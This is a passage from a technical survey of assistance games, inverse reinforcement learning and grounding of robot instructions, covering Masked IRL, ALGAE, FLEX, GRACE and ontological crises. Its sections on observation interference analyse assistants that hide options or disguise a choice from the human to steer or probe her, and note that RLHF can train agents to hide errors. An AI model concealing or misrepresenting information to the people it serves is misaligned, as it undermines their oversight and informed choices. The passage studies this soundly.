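Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and a participant broke one or two, it removed the others. The comparison doesn't include RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues found hard to apply to a game where many of the assistant's actions are single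 steps left or right.

Both players' policies take the same state as input: the blocks, the players' positions and what they carry. The human's goal is a plan that is also a grid of blocks, so it is already expressed in terms the assistant uses. A person who only wanted a cosy house would not have such a grid.

### What a shared view makes possible

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, both players also observe the same state. The task shows how much an assistant can infer from one move. Two blocks are stacked. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and another needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assigns the first shape a probability of 0.25, but the human wants it, so she puts a block at the side.

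Someone working alone would always start with a block at the side when building the first shape, and would do so half the time when building the second. A robot that expects the human to act as if alone therefore raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.4, and wrongly puts its own block on top. Starting with a block on top would also have been wrong, so she can't get the shape she wants with this robot. A robot that expects her to anticipate its inference does better. It infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape, because if she wanted the second, she would have put a block on top to leave no doubt.

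*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. The state is the outside world and the conversation so far, and the user's and assistant's policies both depend on it. The assistant, REVOIR, asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than the penalty for asking.

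Suppose a user asks for a drink and the assistant thinks tea and coffee are equally likely to be the right one. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.8, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can exchange a wrong drink for the right one, and doing so subtracts 0.2, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the assistant should guess. In tests with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of their preferences on household tasks, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

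A human who sees everything also makes these games easier to solve. In the original reduction to a single-player problem, the planner chooses a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the human's full information to remove this exponential growth, by letting the planner work out the human's best action for each goal separately.

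*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* likewise assumes a fully informed human, and its assistant learns only from the human's actions and the rewards. Its algorithms guarantee that, over many rounds, the average reward approaches or exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

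### Giving each player separate observations

People who use AI assistants seldom see everything the assistant sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied what follows from this. A partially observable assistance game keeps everything in the original definition and adds a set of possible observations for each player and a function

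O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A),

which gives the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A when their actions lead to state s′. Each player chooses actions on the basis of their own past observations and actions. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

Finding an optimal pair of policies is much harder than in the fully observed game, because the problem no longer reduces to one with a single decision-maker unless the human and assistant can share all their private information.

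The optimal behavior in these games can differ from what RLHF trains. Suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, for an average payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant turns logging on even though this reveals its errors, whereas RLHF can train an agent to hide errors from an evaluator who misreads the log.

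But an optimal assistant sometimes hides information from the human too. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the human could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. For example, a complete list is more informative than the same list with the third entry always missing, because the human can remove that entry from the complete list but can't recover it from the incomplete one.

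The term "interference" is used rather than "deception" because the human need not end up with false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy and the full specification of the game, she can work out the correct probability of each world state from what she has observed. Interference can then make her less certain, but her beliefs remain calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

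### Hiding options to pass on information

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't can tell her indirectly by changing what she sees. In Emmons and colleagues' example, she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. She sees which are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. It can remove any versions from her list but cannot send her a message. Installing a compatible version gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0.

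Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. If the human picks at random from the full list, she gets 0.4 on average. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions from the list, she gets 1 whichever she picks. Removing them is observation-interfering, since leaving the list alone would have the same effect on the machine and show her more. But every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference. She doesn't have to decode the shortened list, because she can treat it as an ordinary one.

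This incentive depends on the assistant having private information. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the human's observations always determine the assistant's, some optimal pair of policies avoids interfering actions. In the proof, the assistant shows the human whatever it would have hidden, and she acts as if she hadn't seen it. She knows when to do this because she has all the assistant's information. Interference also becomes unnecessary if the assistant can send her messages freely, since it can then tell her which versions are compatible.

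Another theorem covers the assistant's policy as a whole. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from a shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. The policy therefore doesn't interfere with her observations, even though its individual actions do. Emmons and colleagues proved that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. This extends the classic result that a single decision-maker never does worse with more information if they use it well.

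By the same standard, an assistant can interfere by doing nothing. If it knows a door is locked and could show the human this by trying the handle, not trying it withholds information from her.

The version list is an easy case because there is only one possible θ, so the assistant already knows what she wants. If she might want an incompatible version to reproduce a colleague's error, the shortened list could stop her from doing so without her noticing. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose their interference and let users override it.

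### Changing a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere because it needs to learn something from the human. Suppose she is choosing between two computers in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. Later, the assistant will choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for her, and the right choice will be worth 10, while her choice now is worth at most 1.

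Both computers on offer today have CPUs, one from each maker. If she picks the one she likes better, the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. But it can alter the display so that one appears to be a GPU computer. The table gives the average rewards if all her possible preferences are equally likely.

| What happens | Today's choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the real options and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
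| The assistant disguises one option as a GPU computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real options and uses her pick as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She picks her favourite and also sends a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the disguise, her pick shows whether she prefers GPUs. She gets the CPU she likes better only half the time, but this does far less harm than a wrong choice later would. Here the assistant interferes both in its individual actions and at the level of its whole policy.

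The theorem about whole policies still holds, because in the third row she plays optimally and the assistant doesn't interfere. She picks the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", regardless of who made them. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible for a real person, who would have to agree on the code beforehand and then ignore her own preference between the machines. The incentive to interfere arises when she acts naively, which they define as taking the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't change the state of the world.

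If both players can send messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human is naive and the assistant never interferes. Messages from the assistant to the human are not enough, because the assistant is missing information that she has. In practice the assistant could ask her for it, but Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant may have many decisions to make and that asking about each would be cumbersome. REVOIR addresses the same problem by weighing the burden of a question against its benefit, without disguising anything.

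### Leaving out detail to prevent mistakes

Interference can help even when neither player has private information, if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she wants to run a command with one of two flags. One flag is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better flag but not its value. She chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

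With the manual, half the time she chooses between 7 and 0 and picks the better flag with probability 0.999. The other half, she chooses between 1 and 0 and picks it with probability 0.731. Her average reward is

½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 = 3.862.

With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average. She picks it with probability 0.982, so she gets 4 × 0.982 = 3.928 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing her the summary than the manual, even though the manual contains everything in the summary and more.

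The manual does harm in this example because it sometimes reveals that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann chooser is careless when little is at stake. The summary hides this and keeps her careful. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include misreading. The result depends on the Boltzmann model, and it can reverse for a less reliable person. At β = 0.1, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because she then gains more from knowing when the stakes are high than she loses from knowing when they are low. Emmons and colleagues proved that more information never hurts when β is close enough to zero. They leave other models of human error, and tests with real people, for future work.

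### How much the assistant should hide

Hiding an option also discards whatever the human knows about it. To measure this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shop with five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first score of every product. The assistant sees the second score of some products, then hides a fixed number of products. Its best strategy is to hide the products whose second score it expects to be lowest. The human then chooses among the remaining products by the scores she can see.

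The table gives the average value of the chosen product for a human who always picks the highest score she can see.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no scores | Assistant sees all five of its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant has no private information, hiding products can only do harm. An assistant that sees all its scores should hide two or three. If it hides four, it makes the choice for the human, and her own knowledge goes unused. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting showed the same pattern, and the best number to hide rose as the assistant saw more scores. Hiding products is still a crude way to communicate. If the assistant could tell the human its five scores, the average would be 1.48.

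How many products the assistant should hide also depends on how reliably the human chooses. When the assistant saw two scores and the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself, which raised the average from 1.00 to about 1.21. With a more reliable human, the losses from hiding that many products outweighed the gains.

### One world that both players can describe

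The players in these games see different parts of the world, but each game has a single set of states S. The reward is a function of the state, so it can't depend on anything missing from S. The human's θ also assigns a value to every state, including states she can't tell apart. The result about calibrated beliefs requires her to know the specification of the game, which includes S, so she must be aware of every possible state even when she is unsure which one she is in.

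The theorems about messages rely on the same assumption. They require a channel with enough distinct messages to convey everything the sender has observed, and an optimal pair of policies in which the receiver knows what each message means. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that people and assistants will sometimes fail to understand each other. Adding messages to the channel doesn't help if the human has no concept for what the assistant sees.

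Suppose a surgeon in 1840 has an assistant that can detect bacteria, and it detects them on the left of two shiny scalpels. The surgeon believes bad air causes wound fever. His model has states for air quality and for how clean an instrument looks, but none for bacteria. If he knew S, the message "there are bacteria on the left scalpel" would tell him which one to use. In his model, the message is equally likely whether the air is good or bad. If he gave bad air a probability of 0.2 before the message, Bayes' rule leaves it at 0.2, and he is as likely to pick up the left scalpel as the right. Repeating the message or naming the species of bacteria would make no difference.

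The assistant could tell him to use the right-hand scalpel, or hide the left one, much as it shortened the list of CUDA versions. Either would work even though he lacks the concept, if the assistant already knows what he wants. If it doesn't know, his answers can mislead it. Suppose boiling the scalpels would kill the bacteria but blunt the blades, and the assistant asks whether it should boil them. He says no, because in his model boiling only blunts them. An assistant that treats this answer as a preference over S will conclude that he would rather have bacteria in the wound than a blunt scalpel.

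The assistant would learn more by asking the human whether he would accept a blunter blade if fewer patients got wound fever. He can answer that because his model includes both blades and fevers. But to ask it, the assistant has to know which of its own distinctions he can make and describe the consequences in those terms. A partially observable assistance game doesn't provide a way to do this, since it assumes that both players use the same states.

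## Spoken instructions and a robot's own state variables

An assistant can ask a surgeon about blades and fevers only if it knows how those words relate to its own variables. Robots face the same problem whenever people tell them what to do. Researchers call connecting words to a machine's variables "grounding". Another person at a table may understand "stay away" without further explanation, but a robot arm whose state is a list of 19 numbers has to work out what to stay away from and which numbers indicate whether it is doing so.

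Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use such an arm to hand over a mug of coffee. Twelve of the 19 numbers give the position and rotation of the gripper. The other seven give the positions of a person and a laptop and the height of the table. A demonstrator guides the arm along a path and says a few words about it. The path alone is ambiguous because the demonstrator might curve it around the laptop to avoid the laptop or to stay close to the person. The words don't name an object. Hwang and colleagues use the path and the words to interpret each other.

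### Working out what "stay away" refers to

The method gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. Each path is a table of 21 time steps with 19 numbers per step, and the model also gets a description of what the numbers mean. The model then suggests a fuller instruction that would explain why the demonstrator didn't take the shortest path. If her path passes much farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, but no farther from the person or the table, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop". With another demonstration, the same words could become "stay away from the table". If the path avoids two things, the model can return an instruction for each, and the robot learns from both. The comparison helps less when the laptop is right next to the person, just as feature traces helped less when a cup stood next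 to the laptop.

Next, a language model takes the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a relevance mask. For "stay away from the laptop", the model should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

The mask can also affect what "away" means. Suppose one path carries the mug 60 cm directly above the laptop and another passes 40 cm to the side of it. The first path is farther from the laptop in a straight line, but a spill would land on the keyboard. A mask that leaves out the heights steers the reward towards horizontal distance, which is 0 cm for the first path and 40 cm for the second. The researchers' prompts tell the language model to consider particular directions, and one explains that staying away from a low object such as a laptop means keeping a horizontal distance from it.

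### Teaching the reward to ignore the rest

The reward r_θ(s | ℓ) is a neural network with parameters θ that scores a state s given an instruction ℓ. It learns from demonstrations under a version of the Boltzmann model in which the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With only a few demonstrations, the network can easily pick up accidental patterns. If every path around the laptop also brought the arm closer to the person, the network may learn to reward closeness to the person. The masking loss discourages this:

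L_mask(θ) = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)|.

Here m_j is the mark for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to that number alone. The sums run over the states in a demonstration and the 19 numbers, and E is the average over demonstrations. Relevant numbers have m_j = 1, so they drop out. Training minimises

L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ),

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the mask counts. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on a real robot.

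Suppose the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, but the network lowers the reward by 0.4 for each unit added to one of the person's coordinates. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the reward by 0.2 on average. With λ = 10, this adds 2 to the loss for every state. If the pattern was accidental, training can remove it and the network can still fit the demonstrations almost as well.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward can never depend on it, however many demonstrations show the arm avoiding the laptop. With the masking loss, enough demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark. In simulation, both approaches beat a reward without masks when the masks were correct. With masks from a language model, zeroing did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the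 masking loss still helped.

### How much the masks help

The simulated people in these tests had preferences about five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. They could want more of each feature, want less of it or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding indifference to all five. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of these and fine-tuned on 30 others, then measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two new paths higher. Their method did up to 15% better than a reward that takes the instruction as input but has no mask, and the maskless reward needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

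Another test used instructions that left out the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how accurate the resulting masks were.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
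| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the marked numbers were irrelevant. This error does limited harm, because it only means that training doesn't discourage the network from using those numbers. Clarifying an instruction removed many unnecessary marks but also a few necessary ones, as would happen if the model sometimes chose the wrong object.

On new preferences, a reward trained with masks and clarified instructions picked the better path 21.4% more often than one trained without masks on the ambiguous instructions. But Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round. A robot in someone's home couldn't do that, because it wouldn't know which round was most accurate.

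For the test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best path from a recorded set. The picks' shortfall from the best path was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with correct masks. The masks therefore also help with imperfect human demonstrations. But the experts followed preferences that the researchers had assigned, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles other people's descriptions of their own wishes.

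### Choosing among existing variables

Grounding an instruction can involve three tasks. For "stay away from the laptop", the arm only has to choose the right numbers and learn a reward that uses them. For "don't carry it over anything electronic", it has to define a new property from positions and knowledge about objects. For "stay away from the laptop when the coffee is hot", it has to detect that no combination of the 19 numbers can represent the instruction, because none of them records the temperature.

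The maskless reward in Hwang and colleagues' tests is based on *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019). That paper trained a reward on commands such as "go to the cup" and demonstrations in simulated houses. Each house had its own layout and therefore its own state space, so a reward defined on the states of one house would be useless in another. *From Language to Goals* instead defined the reward on what the robot sees, which replaces the shared state space with a shared set of possible observations.

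Each observed image already had 61 layers, one for each class of thing, so the network only had to learn which layers a command referred to. With exact planning, robots using the learned reward succeeded at 36.4% of tasks in new houses, compared with 8.5% for a network that turned commands directly into actions. A reward trained on the true scores reached 65.7%. A common error was rewarding the robot for bringing an object to the right place without putting it down. Some commands were also ambiguous, since a house might have two beds and the robot had no way to ask which one the speaker meant.

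*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose which parts of a scene to keep in the robot's state. The system lists the objects and colours in a scene, and GPT-4 labels each object type and colour by whether it could matter for the instruction. The system then blanks out everything that couldn't. This creates an abstraction map, because images that differ only in the blanked-out parts become the same state. A robot arm trained on the reduced images needed fewer demonstrations than one trained on full images. It did about as well as one trained using hand-written lists of relevant features, which took people much longer to produce. However, the method learns to imitate actions and doesn't infer a reward.

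This method also depends on the speaker mentioning what matters. Suppose she tells a robot to throw away a can and steers it around a drill on the floor, but straight over a shirt. Her words mention neither object, so the system removes both from its images and can't explain the detour. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for pairs of demonstrations like these, where the behaviour differs but the reduced images are the same. They tell a language model how the two scenes differ and ask for possible reasons for the change in behaviour, with a probability for each. A robot that had seen only the detour around the drill later avoided a laptop as well. If no reason stands out, the robot asks the person. In simulation the new method tended to do better than the earlier one, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four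 of nine preferences.

A robot can also learn which variables matter without verbal instruction. *TransMASK* (2026) does this using the training signal from imitation, and assumes that the state already separates into relevant and irrelevant parts.

### Defining a new feature

A simple new feature takes one line of code. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model defines "key ahead" as 1 if the cell in front of the agent contains a key and 0 otherwise. "Locked door ahead" combines two entries for that cell, the object's type and its condition. The model then writes a policy using these features, and people describe any failures in words so that the model can try again.

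Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used code of this kind for IRL. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a few features and repeats four steps:

1. Learn a reward on the current features and plan the best path for it.
2. Show a language model this path and the person's demonstration, and ask which feature explains the difference.
3. Have the model write code that computes the feature from the robot's state.
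4. Add the feature and start again, unless the planned path is now close enough to the demonstration.

In earlier work by Bobu and colleagues, the same job required several feature traces from a person. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, ALGAE scored 0.90 with new goal positions when the missing feature was distance from a laptop. A language model that wrote the whole reward from a task description scored 0.63. When the missing feature was distance from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model scored 0.67.

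ALGAE can only add features, so its feature list may grow too long or stay too specific. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a successor, FLEX, that can also broaden and remove features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop, broaden it to distance from any electronic device, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven navigation tests, FLEX never scored below 0.91. ALGAE scored as low as 0.59, and a method that started from a full list and only removed features scored as low as 0.43. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm thought FLEX understood their intentions better than either alternative. As in the test of Masked IRL, the researchers had assigned the preferences.

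In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) use expert demonstrations instead of instructions. They give a language model states from these demonstrations and from random behaviour, and it writes Python functions intended to score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search then improves the functions. In each round, they give the model a function and some states that the function scored badly, and the model writes a corrected version. The search keeps the functions that best separate the two groups of states.

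In grid worlds where the state lists the type, colour and condition of the object in each cell, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE's reward to separate the states perfectly. Agents trained on that reward always reached a red ball among other objects, while agents trained with a standard imitation method on 2,000 demonstrations reached it 35% of the time. But a reward that separates the states perfectly can still be hard to learn from. In a task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. It was also hard to recover a reward for a simulated humanoid with GRACE, perhaps because language models process long lists of numbers poorly.

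A person who can read Python can check such a reward before a robot uses it. And since GRACE takes no instruction, the model can't misread one. But the robot can learn the person's intentions only from her demonstrations, so GRACE loses the information that made "stay away from the laptop" useful.

### Noticing that no variable will do

None of these methods has a reliable way to report that the state lacks something. The next table compares what each can do.

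| Method | Chooses from a given list | Defines new features | If the state lacks the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-guided abstraction | Yes, objects and colours | No | Chooses from the list anyway |
| Preference-conditioned version | Yes, including things the speaker didn't mention | No | May ask the speaker, but can use only the same list |
| Masked IRL | Yes, the 19 numbers | Only implicitly, within the reward network | Marks some of the 19 numbers anyway |
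| ALGAE | No | Yes, as code | Proposes a feature anyway |
| FLEX | Yes, by removing features | Yes, as code | Proposes a feature anyway |
| GRACE | Yes, within its code | Yes, as code | May fail to separate the states |

ALGAE comes closest to looking for gaps, since it adds features until the robot's path matches the demonstration. But in the simulations, Peng and colleagues measured the match using the true features, including those the robot didn't have yet. The tests therefore show that a language model can often name a missing feature when something else has detected the gap, but not that the robot can detect the gap alone. One of the prompts also requires a feature that is "computable from the state features in the scene (and no other information)", so the model can't answer that the cause lies outside the state.

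FLEX prompts its language model to judge whether the existing features can capture a correction. If they can't, the model proposes a new feature and writes code to compute it. This step checks the list of features, but not whether the state contains the information the code needs.

GRACE might help detect when the state is missing a variable, although Sapora and colleagues don't use it this way. If identical states come from a success and a failure, no function of the state can separate them. So if GRACE's search never separates successes from failures perfectly, the state may lack a needed variable. The search may also have failed to find the right program, or the random behaviour may have reached the goal by accident. Checking the data for identical states with different labels would help to tell these explanations apart.

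Suppose someone wants the mug kept away from the laptop only when the coffee is hot. She demonstrates a detour with hot coffee and a straight path with cold coffee, saying "careful with the laptop" each time. Masked IRL can mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant, but the state doesn't include the coffee's temperature, which is why the paths differ. If she gives equally many demonstrations of each, the learned reward will make both paths equally good, just as a robot without memory concluded that the night guard didn't care which way she went.

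A person could supply a variable the robot can't measure, such as the coffee's temperature, by saying "stay away from the laptop" only when the coffee is hot. The instruction is an input to the reward, so the robot can treat the two cases differently without a thermometer, but only while the person is there to tell it.

Another sensor may also help. In *RM-VLM*, a language model reads task descriptions and lists the propositions that matter for the tasks, and a vision-language model looks for those propositions in camera images. Such a system could include "steam is rising from the mug" even if the arm's state has no entry for steam. This only works for propositions that the camera can show and the vision-language model can recognise.

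### Whether the model reads a word as the speaker does

All the methods that use instructions assume that the language model understands them roughly as the speaker does. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow instructions, lists handling ambiguous language among the field's open safety problems. A word can also seem clear to both sides and still mean different things to them, as "sustainability" did to the two travellers.

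The appendix to Peng and colleagues' paper on language-guided abstraction gives several examples where GPT-4 and the researchers disagreed about what fit a description. For "something to drink water out of", the researchers accepted a bowl, a container or a pan, but GPT-4 left out the pan. For a consonant with a warm colour on it, the researchers accepted wood, brick and a rainbow pattern, and GPT-4 accepted none of these. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, accepting dark red and green stripes but not red and green ones. The researchers also mistakenly left T off their list of consonants, while GPT-4 included it.

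A better language model would probably get the stripes right, but it couldn't settle whether a pan is something to drink out of, because people disagree. Peng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with what the person wants. FLEX likewise fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Suppose someone protects her laptop only because it holds unsaved work. If FLEX broadens her correction to all electronic devices, the arm will take long detours around a calculator she doesn't care about.

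Asking the speaker helps if the robot can tell when to ask. In Peng and colleagues' preference-conditioned method, the robot asks when the model spreads its probabilities over several explanations. In their tests, the model was less certain about personal preferences such as a favourite food than about common ones such as avoiding hot objects. But a model can also be confident in the wrong explanation. If it gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.95 when the speaker wants to avoid anything borrowed, the robot won't ask. Peng and colleagues also point out that text from the internet doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide, so such mistakes are likely to affect some groups more than others.

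A model may even respond best to an instruction that describes the scene falsely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. With ordinary instructions, the model tended to give the reward before the robot had finished. The method therefore searched for wording that fit three expert demonstrations of each task, and the best instructions produced no false positives on those demonstrations. Some of them describe visual patterns that don't correspond to anything in the scene and seem to reflect how the model represents it. These instructions produce better rewards, but they would mislead a person who read them to check what the robot was trying to do.

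Showing the speaker the model's interpretation is a more direct check. In one version of language-guided abstraction, people see the list of objects and colours that GPT-4 has chosen and can edit it before training. Someone who drinks from pans can add the pan. But if she has two identical mugs and wants the robot to use only the one her father gave her, she can't specify which one by editing a list of objects and colours.

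## Translating a goal between two models of one corridor

A robot whose model lacks a variable may later learn a better model. But if its goal is defined in terms of the old model's states, the goal may assign no value to the new ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out which of the new states count as having that temperature.

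The agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that change. He suggests instead that a programmer write the goal for one model she understands, and that a fixed procedure translate it to all the others before the agent starts running.

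### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

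Each model has a finite set of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ for each action x, and a matrix A for the sensor. Column j of Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x in state j, and column j of A gives the probability of each sensor reading in state j. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

To translate the goal, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. An ordinary abstraction map would send each of the five cells to exactly one of the four. De Blanc's map is stochastic, meaning that it gives each new state j a probability φ(i | j) of corresponding to each old state i. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

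U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) U₀(i), with the sum running over the old states i.

### Choosing the map

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match them exactly, and if they are otherwise nearly identical, φ should come close to an exact match. He therefore looks for a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can simulate the other.

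To predict an action's result in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Exact bisimulation would require both pairs of matrices to match exactly, which is impossible when the models give the corridor different lengths. The translation should also approximately preserve sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

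The method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), added up over the columns. It chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over the actions x. The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead, but these products don't exist for the corridor. A₀φ has three rows, one for each reading, while φ⁻¹ has four columns, one for each old cell.

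Moves and readings in the corridor are deterministic, so the divergence for a column is −log q, where q is the probability that the simulation assigns to the correct result. The divergence is 0 if q = 1 and infinite if q = 0.

### The map that hill-climbing found

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, though a better map may exist. The table shows the best φ from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying this φ to a different goal, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

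| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility for standing at the right end | Utility if the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The middle cell splits almost evenly between two old cells. Both were worth 0 under the original goal, so the split has no effect there. Under the second goal, averaging gives the new cell a value halfway between its neighbours'.

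The simulation is poor in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3 to new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to cell 3 or 4. Old cell 4 translates to new cell 5, and old cell 3 translates to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The simulation gives the correct result with a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, and about half the time it puts the agent at the end of the corridor too soon.

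De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, and the two inner cells of the old model come back with probability about 0.85. But the middle cell of the new model comes back with probability 0.28. The best run also wasn't quite optimal. It gives old cell 2 a 0.014 chance of being the new left end for no good reason. A symmetric map without such stray probabilities lowers the total divergence from about 6.88 to 6.79.

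### Why the corridor is an easy case

The agent's sensor detects the right end, so any map that sends the new right end to some other old cell mispredicts the sensor's reading and has infinite divergence. The agent could have found the correct answer without a map, by looking for the cell where the sensor reads "right end". A goal that the sensor can't identify would be a harder test.

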